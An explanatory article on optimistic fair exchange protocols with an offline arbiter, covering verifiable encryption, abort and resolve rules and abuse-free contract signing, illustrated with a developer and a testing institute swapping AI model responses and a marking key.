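# Optimistic fair exchange with an offline third party, and its use for disputes over AI evaluations

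## What a fair exchange is, and why two parties cannot guarantee one alone

Optimistic fair exchange is a family of cryptographic protocols that let two parties swap digital items when neither trusts the other. The parties deal directly, and a neutral third party acts only if one of them complains. In *Optimistic Fair Exchange*, Schunter (2000) describes the underlying guarantee that a participant gives up its signatures, payments or data only if it gets what it expected in return. Cryptographers developed most of the early theory in the 1980s and 1990s for electronic trade, where the items were contracts, electronic cheques and airline tickets. The same problem arises when a company and an outside tester each hold a secret that a test of an AI model depends on.

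Suppose a developer in one country has a new language model, and a public institute in another country wants to know whether the model could help a beginner attack computer networks. They have already run the test. The developer holds the model's 500 responses, and the institute holds the marking key, which lists what a dangerous response to each question would contain. Neither can work out the score alone, so one of them has to send its file first. If the institute sends the key, the developer can mark the responses in private and, if it dislikes the score, falsely claim to have lost them in a disk failure. It can also train its next model against the key. If the developer sends the responses, the institute can announce any score it likes, and the developer cannot check it without the key. Returning the file afterwards doesn't solve the problem, because the recipient can keep a copy.

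In some real tests, both sides already have something to keep secret. In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a double-blind evaluation of one of its smaller Gemini models, in which the evaluator does not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and the developer does not see the questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Google DeepMind could not see the model's responses either.

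### What counts as fair

An exchange is fair if, once it is over, either both parties hold what the other promised them or neither does. Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, in *Fair Exchange* (2003), make this precise. Each party starts with an item and a description of the item it wants, and a checking function returns "true" only if an item matches a description. A protocol then has to satisfy three requirements:

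- Effectiveness: if both parties follow the protocol, neither wants to give up and both items match their descriptions, each party ends with the other's item.
- Termination: a party that follows the protocol eventually reaches a definite end, either success or abort.
- Fairness: if someone deviates from the protocol, or an item does not match, no honest party wins or loses anything valuable.

The effectiveness requirement rules out a protocol in which nobody sends anything, which would be fair and would terminate. The clause about wanting to give up is needed because messages on some networks can take arbitrarily long, so a waiting party cannot tell whether its counterpart is slow or has quit. The protocol must let the waiting party quit, even though this may end an exchange that would have succeeded.

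The definition depends heavily on the descriptions. A computer can check a signature or an electronic coin against its description, and it can compare a common software package with a published fingerprint. A promise of "high performance" is too vague to check this way. The developer can verify that the marking key it received is the one the institute fixed before the test, but no function can determine whether the key is any good.

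Definitions also differ in what happens to a party that is cheated. N. Asokan's 1998 thesis, which Pagnia and colleagues follow, separated strong fairness from weak fairness. Under strong fairness, the honest party never ends up at a disadvantage. Under weak fairness it may, but it holds proof that it behaved correctly, which it can take to an outside authority such as a court. Pagnia and colleagues extend this distinction into a seven-step scale. At the top, the system restores fairness without the cheat's help. Lower down, the victim gets compensation instead of the item, or has to start a dispute outside the system, and the bottom step provides no fairness. They add that in most countries nobody yet knew what form of proof a court would accept. If the parties are states, there may be no court with authority over both.

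### The tools

A digital signature uses two numbers, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer computes the signature from the message and the private key, so nobody else can produce it, and anyone can check it with the public key.

Public-key encryption uses such a pair in reverse, so that anyone can encrypt a message with the public key but only the holder of the private key can read it. *Abuse-Free Optimistic Contract Signing* (Garay, Jakobsson and MacKenzie, 1999) uses the ElGamal encryption scheme for its protocol. In ElGamal, all arithmetic is on remainders after division by a large prime, and everyone shares a fixed number $g$. Bob's private key is a number $x$ and his public key is $y = g^x$. To send him a message $m$, Alice picks a random $r$ and sends the pair $(y^r m,\; g^r)$. Bob raises the second part to the power $x$, which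 gives $g^{rx} = y^r$, and divides the first part by it to recover $m$. An eavesdropper sees $y$ and $g^r$ but cannot feasibly compute $y^r$ from them.

A commitment is the digital version of a sealed envelope. A party publishes a value computed from its document and some random bits. Outsiders learn nothing about the document from this value, but when the party later reveals the document and the random bits, they can check that the document has not changed.

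An enclave is a protected area of a processor, designed to hide its contents even from the machine's operator. Attestation is a hardware-signed report of which software the enclave is running. According to *Attestable Audits* (2025), the chip measures the firmware and the enclave's base software, then signs the chain of measurements with a secret key that nobody can extract. Researchers have found several ways to attack enclaves, but because the measurements cover the base software, clients can stop accepting a version with a known vulnerability.

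With these tools the developer can sign the responses so nobody can swap them later, and the institute can commit to its marking key before the test so it cannot rewrite the key after seeing the responses. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading either. But none of these tools forces either party to send anything. Having an enclave do the marking helps a good deal, but an enclave can reach the outside world only through the machine that houses it. If that machine belongs to the developer, the developer can drop the message that carries the score.

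### The last useful message

A party holds the other's item once it has enough information to compute that item feasibly. When two parties both follow a protocol with a fixed number of messages, neither holds the other's item at the start, and both do at the end. One message must therefore be the last to change whether its recipient holds the other's item. If A sends that message to B, then B does not hold A's item just before it is sent. But A must already hold B's item, because A holds it at the end, no later message changes who holds what, and A learns nothing by sending a message. A can therefore stop before sending the message and have B's item without giving B its own.

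Pagnia and colleagues credit the result to a 1980 technical report from Haifa by Even and Yacobi, and restate it in terms of rounds. Suppose A first has enough of B's item after round $n$. B distrusts A, so it will take part in round $n$ only if it had enough of A's item in some earlier round. The exchange was already unfair to A at that earlier round.

Adding more steps only moves the problem to another exchange. The two sides can first swap encrypted items and inspect them as far as the encryption allows, but they then have to swap the decryption keys, and that exchange also has a last useful message. An exchange of signed promises to deliver has the same problem.

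Two parties alone cannot guarantee a fair exchange even when every message arrives, as a contributor to the Cryptography mailing list pointed out in the thread *Proposal of a fair contract signing protocol*. The argument above does not depend on losing any messages. This differs from the two generals problem, in which two armies can never be certain that they have agreed on an attack because the enemy may capture any messenger. Garbinato and Rickebusch (2010) proved a related result for synchronous networks, where messages arrive within a known time. They showed that fair exchange has no solution in these networks unless the participants can identify a process that they all already trust.

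*Contract Signing, Optimism, and Advantage* (Chadha, Mitchell and colleagues, 2003) states that "no fixed-length two-party protocol can be fair" and relates this limit to a famous result about consensus. On a network with unbounded delays, no deterministic protocol can guarantee that a group of computers will agree on a common value if even one of them may crash. Pagnia and Gärtner had worked on the same connection in 1999. *Fair exchange is incomparable to consensus* (Orzan and Torabi Dashti, 2008) shows that neither problem is harder than the other in at least one setting, contrary to the folklore that fair exchange is harder. In that setting, machines fail only by crashing and have a failure detector, a component that reports which other machines seem to be down. Some classes of detector make fair exchange solvable but leave consensus unsolvable, and the reverse is true for others.

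### Giving up the secret bit by bit

The argument about the last message assumes that a party either has the other's item or doesn't. Gradual release, which Even, Blum and others proposed in the early 1980s, lets both parties approach having it in small steps. Each side sends its item encrypted, then they take turns sending their decryption keys one bit at a time, ideally with a proof that each bit is genuine. If one side stops, both know most of the other's key and can find the missing bits by trying every possibility. The side that stopped is at most one bit ahead, so its search is at best half as long.

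That is tolerable only if both sides search at about the same speed. Suppose the developer can try a trillion keys a second and the institute a billion, and the developer stops when it lacks 50 bits and the institute lacks 51. The developer has at most $2^{50}$ keys to try and finishes within about 19 minutes, while the institute has up to $2^{51}$ and may need 26 days. AI developers routinely run large-scale computations, and a public testing institute is unlikely to match their computing power.

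A participant whose next message fails to arrive also cannot be sure whether the other side is continuing or has stopped, and perhaps signed a contract with somebody else. Garay and colleagues call this problem "uncertain termination". Nor can the participant see whether the other side is running the search. If the institute abandons the exchange and the developer finishes the search, the result is unfair, and the institute may never find out.

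When goods divide naturally into portions, the parties can exchange them without a key search. A network provider can supply a minute of access, take payment for it, and lose at most a minute's worth if the customer disappears. The portions must be nearly equal in value, and smaller portions require more messages. The institute could similarly trade one line of its marking key for one response, 500 times, but this would be a poor way to reach a verdict. If the question is whether the model crosses some threshold of danger, a developer that sees the count of dangerous responses climbing has a strong reason to stop at, say, the 150th response, leaving the institute with a score that the developer can dismiss as incomplete.

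Rabin in 1983, and Ben-Or and colleagues in 1990, accepted a small chance of unfairness instead. In these protocols, the chance is about $1/n$ after roughly $n$ rounds of communication, so reducing it to one in a thousand requires about a thousand rounds. Pagnia and colleagues did not consider such protocols practical, because they depend on contracts of a particular form or on channels with a limited delay.

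### A third party in the middle

The problem is easy to solve if both sides trust a third party, called the arbiter. Each side sends the arbiter its item and a description of what it wants in return. The arbiter checks each item against the other side's description and forwards both items if both match. Otherwise it forwards neither. An arbiter that handles every exchange this way is an online third party, and the earliest published fair exchange protocols used one.

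The drawback is that the arbiter must take part in every exchange. It has to be reachable whenever anyone wants to trade, and with many users it becomes a bottleneck. Chadha and colleagues also cite delay, fees and privacy as reasons to avoid using one. In the simple version, the arbiter sees every item. If all countries sent their model tests to one such body, it would accumulate the marking keys and the most dangerous responses of every model tested, and would be an obvious target for spies. Some protocols keep the arbiter from learning anything useful about the items on its own, but it still has to take part in each exchange.

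Trusting the arbiter also takes work, because the parties need to know which protocol it is actually running. This requires inspecting its code and secure hardware. They will usually leave the inspection to experts, so in practice they are trusting the experts.

The arbiter must also check the items, but it cannot know in advance what every customer will want. If each party supplies a small program that examines the other's item and returns yes or no, a party can cheat, as Pagnia and colleagues show. Party A writes a program that first sends B's item to A and then returns no. The arbiter cancels the exchange as instructed, but A already has the item. A sandbox, a closed environment that blocks forbidden commands, stops the crude version of this trick, but hidden channels are much harder to close. An institute's marking program, running over a developer's confidential data, would carry the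 same risk.

Most of the arbiter's work also goes into exchanges that would have succeeded without it. Parties who know they cannot gain by cheating have little reason to try, and the arbiter's power to put things right may deter them as effectively as its presence. The argument about the last message proves that two parties need a third, but not that the third party must watch the exchange. If A stops early and B can take the evidence to an arbiter able to complete or cancel the exchange, can the arbiter stay out of it until then?

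## 1997 to 1998: a third party that acts only on complaint

An arbiter can stay out of an exchange until someone complains, if the complaint gives it the means to complete or cancel the exchange. N. Asokan, Matthias Schunter and Michael Waidner described protocols of this kind in *Optimistic Protocols for Fair Exchange* (1997). The approach is optimistic in that it suits the common case, in which both parties behave correctly. In *Fairness in Electronic Commerce* (1998), Asokan credits Bürk and Pfitzmann with outlining the idea earlier, in 1990, for exchanging a payment for goods or a receipt.

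The parties first agree on what they will swap and which arbiter they will call on if something goes wrong. One of them, the originator, takes the risk of sending its item first. If the responder sends nothing back, the originator complains to the arbiter.

### What the arbiter can do about a missing item

The arbiter's options depend on the kind of item. It can produce some items itself, such as contracts, and Asokan calls these generatable. To make a contract, the parties exchange signed promises, each containing the hash (a short fingerprint that nobody can reverse) of a secret number, and then reveal the two numbers. They agree beforehand that a valid contract consists of both promises together with either both numbers or the arbiter's signature. If the responder disappears after making its promise, the arbiter signs the two promises and the originator has its contract.

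An item is revocable if the arbiter can have it taken back after delivery. Suppose the originator pays by credit card and the goods never arrive. The arbiter cannot supply the goods, but the card issuer can cancel the payment if it trusts the arbiter's word.

For items that are neither generatable nor revocable, the arbiter can only issue an affidavit. The originator gives the arbiter its own item and its evidence, and the arbiter asks the responder for the missing item. If none arrives, the arbiter signs an affidavit stating that the responder can collect the originator's item at any time. This gives the originator only weak fairness. A dishonest originator can also misuse the procedure by completing an exchange normally, blocking the responder's connection to the arbiter and then complaining. The arbiter will issue an affidavit because it cannot reach the responder. To clear itself, the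 responder needs a receipt from the original exchange, which Asokan's protocol for such items provides in a fifth message.

The files in the AI evaluation are difficult items under this classification. Nobody can revoke a marking key that the developer has already read, and the arbiter cannot write 500 model responses it has never seen. The institute could use an affidavit to show that it had done its part, but it would still have no score.

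Such items can be made generatable. A software merchant, for example, can deposit a copy of its program with the arbiter before any sale, and the arbiter can then give a copy to any customer the merchant cheats. But if developers and institutes did this, the arbiter would collect all their secrets, as an online arbiter would.

*Optimistic Fair Exchange of Digital Signatures* (Asokan, Shoup and Waidner, 1998) leaves the copy with the other party instead. Each side encrypts its item with the arbiter's public key and gives the encrypted copy to its counterpart, with a proof that it contains the right item. The counterpart cannot decrypt the copy, and the arbiter, which can, receives it only if someone complains. *Off-line Fair Payment Protocols using Convertible Signatures* (Boyd and Foo, 1998) traces this method to slightly earlier work by Wenbo Mao.

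A cheated party therefore gets the item itself, whereas earlier protocols might have provided only a substitute or an affidavit. The items also keep their usual format, so banks and airlines do not have to redesign their electronic cheques and tickets for customers to exchange them fairly.

### Reducing each item to one secret number

Suppose a traveller, A, has a signed electronic cheque and an airline, B, has a signed electronic ticket. Before exchanging these, each party reduces its signature to a single secret number $s$ and a public value $d = \theta(s)$. The function $\theta$ is easy to compute and hard to reverse. It is also a homomorphism, which means that applying $\theta$ to a combination of two inputs gives the same result as applying $\theta$ to each input and combining the results.

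With RSA, a widely used signature scheme, this step is trivial. The signature on a message is the number $s$ whose $e$-th power, divided by a public modulus, leaves the hash of the message as its remainder. So $\theta(s) = s^e$, and $d$ is the hash, which anyone can compute. For example, with a modulus of 33, $e = 3$ and a hash of 4, the signature is 16, because $16^3 = 4096$ leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33. Real moduli are far too large for anyone to find the signature by trial, and Asokan and colleagues assumed 1,024 bits.

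Other schemes, such as Schnorr's, take slightly more work. A Schnorr signature is a pair of numbers $(c, z)$. The signer reveals $c$ and $u = g^z$ but keeps $z$ secret. The other party can use $c$, $u$ and the message to check that $z$ would complete a valid signature, but cannot compute $z$.

The secret number can also unlock a file. The developer could encrypt its 500 responses with a key derived from one secret number, and the institute could do the same for its marking key with a second number. They would send each other the encrypted files and then exchange the two numbers fairly. This would guarantee that each side could open the file it had received, but not that the file contained what the sender had promised. For that, Asokan and colleagues cite Franklin and Reiter's suggestion that an independent authority certify the quality of the data.

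### Verifiable encryption

If A simply encrypted its secret $s_A$ for the arbiter and gave the result to B, B could not tell whether it contained $s_A$ or nonsense until it complained. Verifiable encryption solves this with a technique called cut-and-choose. A prepares many sealed packages, and B picks at random which ones to inspect. The parties carry out the following steps 40 times in parallel:

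1. A picks a random number $s'$, called a mask, and encrypts it with the arbiter's public key. It sends B a hash of the encrypted mask together with $\theta(s')$. A can no longer change either value, and B cannot yet see them.
2. B tosses a coin and tells A the result.
3. On heads, A reveals the random choices behind the mask and its encryption. On tails, A sends the encrypted mask and the masked secret $s'' = s' + s_A$.
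4. On heads, B repeats A's computation and checks that it gives the same hash. On tails, B computes $\theta(s'') - d_A$, which should equal $\theta(s')$, and checks this value and the encrypted mask against the hash.

The plus and minus signs stand for the signature scheme's own operations, which for RSA are multiplication and division. In the small example above, let the mask be 5. Its cube leaves a remainder of 26 when divided by 33, so $\theta(s') = 26$. The masked secret is $5 \times 16 = 80$, which leaves 14. On tails, B cubes 14 to get 5, then divides by the hash, 4. The result is 26, because $26 \times 4 = 104$ leaves 5. This matches $\theta(s')$, so the check succeeds. B can learn nothing about the signature from 14 without the mask. If B later complains, the arbiter decrypts the mask, 5, and B divides 14 by 5 to recover the signature, 16.

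B can recover the secret from a single good package among those that come up tails, so to cheat, A must make all of those packages bad. A must also make every package that comes up heads good, because B will open it. A therefore has to predict all 40 tosses, and its chance of doing so is about $2^{-40}$, or one in a trillion.

A also attaches a label to the encryption, and the arbiter decrypts only for someone who supplies the matching label. In practice, A encrypts a hash of the label along with each mask. The encryption scheme must prevent anyone from altering a ciphertext in a useful way, or B could replace A's label with its own.

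For Schnorr and similar signatures, the whole procedure takes about 4 KB of data and under 2,000 modular multiplications per party. For RSA it takes about 7 KB, but with $e = 3$ each party needs at most 160 multiplications. Boyd and Foo thought verifiable encryption might be too inefficient for everyday payments, though they accepted that efficiency matters less for a one-off exchange such as an important contract. A model evaluation is more like an important contract, and the data and computation required would be negligible.

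A could fit the entire proof in one message by deriving the coin tosses from a hash of its own messages. But A could then privately try many sets of packages until the tosses came out in its favour, so Asokan and colleagues would raise the number of repetitions to about 80. Boyd and Foo object that B could show a one-message proof to anyone, and that the proof would commit A to the deal almost as firmly as the signature itself. The private contract signatures that Garay and colleagues introduced in 1999 avoid this problem because they convince only their addressee.

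### The main exchange

The full protocol has seven steps. It uses a one-way function $f$, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.

1. A sends $d_A$, with any further information that B needs to check it.
2. B checks that $d_A$ belongs to the promised signature and stops if it does not. Otherwise B sends $d_B$ with its own further information.
3. A checks $d_B$ and stops if it is wrong. Otherwise A picks a random secret $r$ and computes $v = f(r)$, which serves as the reference number of the exchange. A then gives B a verifiable encryption of $s_A$, called $\alpha$. Its label contains $v$, $d_B$ and a description of B's function $\theta_B$.
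4. B stops if the proof fails. Otherwise B gives A a verifiable encryption of $s_B$, called $\beta$, with $v$ as its label.
5. If B's proof fails or never arrives, A sends the arbiter an abort request. Otherwise A sends $s_A$ to B.
6. B checks that $\theta_A(s_A) = d_A$. If the number is wrong or missing, B sends the arbiter a resolve request, called B-resolve. Otherwise B sends $s_B$ to A, reconstructs A's signature and stops.
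7. A checks that $\theta_B(s_B) = d_B$. If the number is wrong or missing, A sends its own resolve request, called A-resolve. Otherwise A reconstructs B's signature and the exchange is over.

If nothing goes wrong, the arbiter does not learn that the exchange took place. Before step 3, either party can simply stop, because neither has given the other anything useful. Once B holds $\alpha$, B can ask the arbiter to open it, so A has to cancel formally to leave.

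### What a complaint must contain

The arbiter keeps a list with three kinds of entry, each filed under a reference number $v$. An abort entry means A has cancelled the exchange. A deposit entry contains B's secret number, which B handed over when it asked for A's. A no-abort entry means A has already used the arbiter to get B's item and may no longer cancel.

When A asks to abort, the arbiter computes $v = f(r)$ and searches the list. If it finds a matching deposit, it gives A the number $s_B$ from that entry. If it finds a no-abort entry, it refuses the request. Otherwise it adds an abort entry and confirms that the exchange is cancelled.

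When B asks to resolve, the arbiter looks for an abort entry. If there is one, it tells B that the exchange was aborted. If there is none, it stores $s_B$ in a deposit entry and decrypts $\alpha$ for B. An A-resolve works similarly. If the arbiter finds no abort entry, it adds a no-abort entry and decrypts $\beta$ for A.

| Complaint | What it must contain | Why the arbiter needs it |
|---|---|---|
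| Abort request (A only) | The secret $r$ | B and outsiders know only $v$ and cannot compute $r$ from it, so only A can cancel. |
| | $d_B$ and the description of $\theta_B$ | If B has already resolved, these identify the deposit that belongs to A. |
| B-resolve | $\alpha$ and $v$ | $\alpha$ lets B recover A's secret once the arbiter decrypts it, and $v$ shows whether A has cancelled. |
| | B's own secret $s_B$ and the description of $\theta_B$ | This is the price of A's item. The arbiter uses both to rebuild the label on $\alpha$ and keeps $s_B$ for A. |
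| A-resolve | $\beta$ | It lets A recover B's secret once the arbiter decrypts it. |
| | The secret $r$ | It shows that the request comes from A, and $f(r)$ is the label on $\beta$. |

Because of the label, the arbiter doesn't have to judge B's item. Suppose the airline sends an invented number in place of $s_B$. The arbiter applies $\theta_B$ to it and puts the result into the label. Since the result differs from the $d_B$ that A put into the label on $\alpha$, the labels don't match and the arbiter refuses to decrypt. The arbiter doesn't need to know that the number stands for a ticket, or what the ticket is worth. The false deposit doesn't harm A either, because A's abort request specifies the true $d_B$ and the arbiter will not confuse the two.

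A does not have to give the arbiter $s_A$ when it resolves. B would not have sent $\beta$ without first accepting $\alpha$, so B can already get $s_A$ from the arbiter, and the no-abort entry stops A from blocking this. B does have to hand over its own item when it resolves, because it can complain as soon as it holds $\alpha$, when A may not yet have received anything from B.

None of these complaints contains evidence that the other party misbehaved. Asokan points out that a party may give up just because the network is slow, even if no one has broken the rules. The arbiter's task is much easier than that of a court holding an affidavit, because it only has to complete or cancel the exchange consistently and never has to decide who was at fault.

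Complaints to the arbiter must be confidential. If A could read B's resolve request in transit, A could copy $s_B$ and submit an abort request before B's request arrived. If B could read A's resolve request, B could copy $r$ and cancel the exchange in A's name.

### When both parties complain

The arbiter handles requests one at a time, so even complaints sent at the same moment have a definite order. There are three orders in which a later complaint might seem to undo an earlier one.

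**Abort, then B-resolve.** A has sent $\alpha$ and aborts while waiting for $\beta$, and the arbiter adds an abort entry. B had in fact sent $\beta$, but the network was slow. When $s_A$ fails to arrive, B sends a resolve request, and the arbiter replies that the exchange has been aborted. A may still receive $\beta$ later but cannot use it, because the abort entry also blocks an A-resolve, so neither party gets the other's item.

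**B-resolve, then abort.** After receiving $\alpha$, B sends A nothing and goes straight to the arbiter, where it deposits $s_B$ and gets what it needs to recover $s_A$. A, having received nothing, asks to abort. The arbiter finds the deposited $s_B$ and gives it to A, so both parties have what they wanted. Liu, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Towards Fairness of Cryptocurrency Payments*, note that the arbiter has to save B's item so that it can answer A's later request fairly.

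A might try to cheat by withholding $s_A$ after it receives $\beta$, using an A-resolve to get $s_B$, and then asking to abort so that B cannot get $s_A$. The arbiter finds the no-abort entry and refuses. B, still waiting for $s_A$, sends a resolve request and gets it, so both parties again have what they wanted.

If A aborts first and then tries an A-resolve, the arbiter also refuses. If both parties ask to resolve, in either order, both get their items. Network speed may determine whether an exchange succeeds, but it cannot result in only one party getting its item.

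### Timeliness and the case against time-outs

Timeliness means that each party can at any time bring the exchange to a fair end without the other's cooperation. Asokan, Schunter and Waidner's first designs lacked this property. Only the originator could call the arbiter, so a responder that had sent its part could not find out whether the exchange would go through. The designers therefore set an overall time limit, after which the arbiter would no longer help.

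Asokan later explained why no choice of limit works well. If the limit is short, an honest originator whose connection fails may miss it and lose its item without getting anything in return. A long limit leaves the responder waiting without knowing the outcome, and if its computer crashes during the wait, the responder may be unable to prove later that it behaved correctly.

An attacker can also exploit a time limit. Liu and colleagues examined a 2016 payment protocol by Heilman and colleagues in which Alice buys a voucher, which is a digital signature, from Bob. Alice locks her payment on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many computers. Bob can claim the money by publishing the signature there before a deadline, after which Alice can take it back. If an attacker slows Bob's connection, the deadline may pass after the signature becomes public but before the ledger confirms Bob's claim.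 Alice can then copy the signature and recover her money. Bob can prove afterwards what happened, but he has neither the voucher nor the payment.

In the 1998 protocol, A can abort while it waits for $\beta$ and can use an A-resolve after sending $s_A$. B can walk away before sending $\beta$ and can use a B-resolve afterwards. Each party still uses a clock to decide when to give up, but they don't need to agree on a time limit. If A aborts too early, it may cancel an exchange that would have succeeded. If B resolves too early, it involves the arbiter unnecessarily. In either case, no honest party gives up its item without getting the other's.

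Boyd and Foo's payment scheme has no abort request. The customer sends a partial signature, which only the merchant can check but the arbiter can convert into a full one. The merchant then sends the goods, and the customer replies with a full signature. Only the merchant can start a dispute, so a customer who sends the partial signature and hears nothing cannot cancel. The merchant may wait before sending the goods through the arbiter and collecting the payment, and by then a travel ticket, for example, may have expired. Boyd and Foo acknowledge that they leave the problem of stale goods open and suggest expiry times as a remedy.

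Signing a contract without a common deadline takes one more message. Schunter proved that signing with an offline arbiter takes at least three messages if the network has a known maximum delay. Without such a maximum it takes four, unless the arbiter also helps whenever someone checks the contract. The contract protocol described above uses four messages, two for promises and two for secret numbers. If the parties dropped the last message and let a contract count as valid without the responder's number, the originator could collect the responder's promise, abort, and still hold a valid contract. Letting only the responder abort would prevent this, but the originator could then no longer end the exchange when it chose.

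Timeliness does not guarantee a quick result. Asokan and colleagues claim that their protocol prevents losses on perishable data such as stock quotes as long as the arbiter is available. In his thesis, however, Asokan calls the optimistic approach inappropriate for time-sensitive items, because an attacker may block a party's connection to the arbiter for an unknown period. An online arbiter has the same weakness. If a regulator needed a test score before a model's launch date, the developer might gain by delaying the institute's complaint until after the launch, even though the institute would eventually get a fair outcome.

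### What the arbiter has to do, and what it learns

The fairness of the 1998 protocol depends on the arbiter being honest and on the parties eventually being able to reach it. In the security proof, an attacker plays one of the parties and controls the network, and can delay the honest party's requests for any finite time. The proof also assumes an idealised hash function that returns random values. Under these conditions, a cheating party learns nothing useful about the honest party's signature until the honest party is practically certain to get the cheating party's signature.

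A dishonest arbiter could decrypt $\alpha$ for B and tell A that the exchange was cancelled. The protocol does not protect A against this, but a companion paper by the same authors describes a contract-signing version in which a cheating arbiter will eventually be caught.

The arbiter must also, in principle, keep its list forever. If it deleted an abort entry, B could return years later with $\alpha$ and get a cheque that A believed it had cancelled. Asokan suggests that in practice the arbiter announce a maximum lifetime for its records, perhaps several years. Liu and colleagues moved the list to a program on the Ethereum blockchain, so that the arbiter does not have to store anything.

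What the arbiter learns depends on the complaint. B's resolve request contains $s_B$, which is the signature itself if B's item is an RSA signature. If $s_B$ unlocks the institute's marking key, an arbiter that also had the encrypted file could read it. Decrypting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ reveals less, because the arbiter sees only the masks and the complainant does the final subtraction. But an arbiter that had recorded the masked secrets as they passed between the parties could do the subtraction too.

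The parties can prevent this by blinding their items, or disguising them with random numbers that the arbiter does not know. Asokan and colleagues note that standard techniques suffice. For example, A and B can privately agree on a random number $k$ for each item and exchange $s + k$ instead of $s$. Because $\theta$ is a homomorphism, both can compute the new public value $d + \theta(k)$, and the rest of the protocol works as before. The arbiter sees only a random-looking number, and each party subtracts $k$ at the end to recover the item.

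With blinding, the arbiter learns nothing useful about the items if both parties are honest, though a dishonest party could still tell it everything. The arbiter does learn that the exchange with reference number $v$ had a problem, and when. It need not learn who the parties are, because a complainant shows its right to complain with $r$ or with its own item and does not have to sign the request.

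## 1999 to 2003: keeping either side from proving that it controls the outcome

A fair exchange can still leave one party worse off. Suppose Alice is selling a painting to Bob for $100,000. They sign the contract using the protocol in which each side first sends a signed promise and then reveals a secret number. Alice sends her promise and Bob returns his. She can now reveal her number and complete the sale, or she can tell the arbiter that Bob never answered and cancel it. Before deciding, she shows Bob's promise to Val, a rival buyer. The promise carries Bob's ordinary signature, so Val can check that Alice has a buyer at $100,000. Alice then cancels the contract with Bob if Val offers $110,000, or completes it if Val loses interest.

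The exchange is fair either way, because Alice and Bob both end up with a contract or neither does. But Bob has set aside $100,000 and given Alice something to bargain with, and she has given him nothing in return. Since he holds Alice's promise, he could protect himself by asking the arbiter to complete the contract, but he has little reason to do so while he thinks her reply is just slow.

An AI developer could treat a testing institute the same way. Suppose the two agree to sign a joint statement of a test score. Once the developer holds the institute's promise, it can show the promise to a regulator in another country and ask for a lighter test there, then decide whether to let the original statement take effect.

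In 1999, Garay and colleagues called a contract-signing protocol abuse-free if neither party can, at any point, prove to an outsider that it has the power to decide whether the contract is completed or cancelled.

### What it takes to convince an outsider

Abuse is harder to prevent when the outsider, Val, can work more closely with the cheat. In an off-line attack, the cheat sends Val a single message, but in an on-line attack the two can exchange as many messages as they like during the protocol.

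The 1998 protocol with verifiable encryption resists only the off-line attack. In that protocol, Bob's coin tosses decide which of Alice's sealed packages she must open. If Bob later sends Val a record of the tosses and answers, the record proves nothing, because he could have chosen the tosses first and then prepared packages to suit them, filling the unopened ones with nonsense. But if Val is in contact with Bob during the exchange and dictates each toss, Bob cannot prepare packages to suit the tosses in advance. He passes Val's tosses to Alice, and her correct answers convince Val that she has committed herself. According to Garay and colleagues, every earlier contract-signing protocol was open to on-line attacks, and all the other optimistic ones were open to off-line attacks too.

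The evidence shown to an outsider may also be out of date. Alice can show Val the same promise an hour after completing or cancelling the contract, and Val cannot see the messages Alice holds back. Kähler, Küsters and Wilke (2006), in *A Dolev-Yao-based Definition of Abuse-free Protocols*, conclude that a single message can show at most that the cheat "is or was and still might be" in control. They count a protocol as abusive if it lets the cheat show even this, because an uncertain claim may lead Val to raise an offer.

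Kremer and Raskin (2002) modelled two contract-signing protocols as games, but they had to mark by hand which situations would convince an outsider. Kähler and colleagues later replaced this step with a general test. In their test, Val runs some check on the cheat's message, such as verifying a signature. The check is convincing if the cheat cannot produce a message that passes it without having, or having had, control. By this standard, the contract protocol with signed promises is abusive, and the protocol that Garay and colleagues proposed to replace it is abuse-free.

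### A promise that only Bob can believe

The new protocol replaces the signed promise with a private contract signature, which convinces Bob but nobody else. To promise Bob that she will sign a contract $m$, Alice creates an ElGamal encryption $X$ with the arbiter's public key and sends it with a proof of this statement:

> Either $X$ encrypts the number 1 and I can sign $m$ as Alice, or $X$ encrypts the number 2 and I can sign $m$ as Bob.

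Alice encrypts 1, which makes the first half true. When Bob checks the proof, he knows that he did not make it and that nobody else has his private key. The second half must therefore be false, so Alice made the proof and $X$ encrypts 1.

Val cannot tell a real promise from Alice apart from one that Bob invented, because Bob could have encrypted 2 himself and used his own key to prove the same statement, and only the arbiter can decrypt $X$.

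The proof must hide which half is true. It builds on a standard way to prove knowledge of the number $x$ behind a public key $y = g^x$:

1. The prover picks a random number $k$ and sends $a = g^k$.
2. The verifier replies with a random number $c$, called the challenge.
3. The prover answers with $z = k + cx$, and the verifier accepts if $g^z = a\,y^c$.

Somebody who doesn't know $x$ can pass only by guessing the challenge $c$. Anyone who knows $c$ beforehand can choose $z$ first and then calculate $a = g^z / y^c$. For example, suppose all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 23, with $g = 2$ and $y = 16$. A cheat who expects the challenge 3 can choose $z = 5$ and calculate $a = 16$. The check succeeds because both sides equal 9, even though the cheat doesn't know that $x$ is 4.

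An either-or proof relies on this weakness. It has a separate challenge for each half, and the two challenges must add up to a hash of the contract and the opening values. Alice picks the challenge for Bob's half in advance and fakes that half. The hash then determines the challenge for her own half, which she could not predict, so she has to answer it honestly. Bob could forge the proof by faking Alice's half and answering his own, and nobody can tell from a finished proof which challenge was picked first.

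Alice or the arbiter can turn the promise into an ordinary signature by proving publicly that $X$ encrypts 1. This rules out the second half of the statement, so anyone can conclude that Alice signed. Alice can give the proof because she knows the random number she used in the encryption, and the arbiter can because it can decrypt $X$. Bob can't, because he doesn't know the number and can't decrypt $X$. But he knows from the start, without contacting the arbiter, that the arbiter will be able to convert the promise. The scheme has two versions, only one of which lets outsiders see whether Alice or the arbiter did the conversion.

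The security proof treats the hash function as ideal and assumes that nobody can feasibly tell an encryption of 1 from an encryption of 2. It also requires Bob to know his own private key. If Bob and Val instead created the key together and each kept half, Bob could not forge Alice's promise without Val's help, so Val would believe that a promise he showed came from Alice. Garay and colleagues see only one technical defence: the authority that registers public keys must make Bob prove, without outside help, that he knows the private key.

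Enclaves make a similar trick possible. Bob could keep his key in an enclave and use attestation to show Val that the software inside never makes forgeries. A registration check might not catch this, because the enclave can produce a proof of knowledge of the key. A developer and an institute that already use enclaves for their tests would have to rule this out separately.

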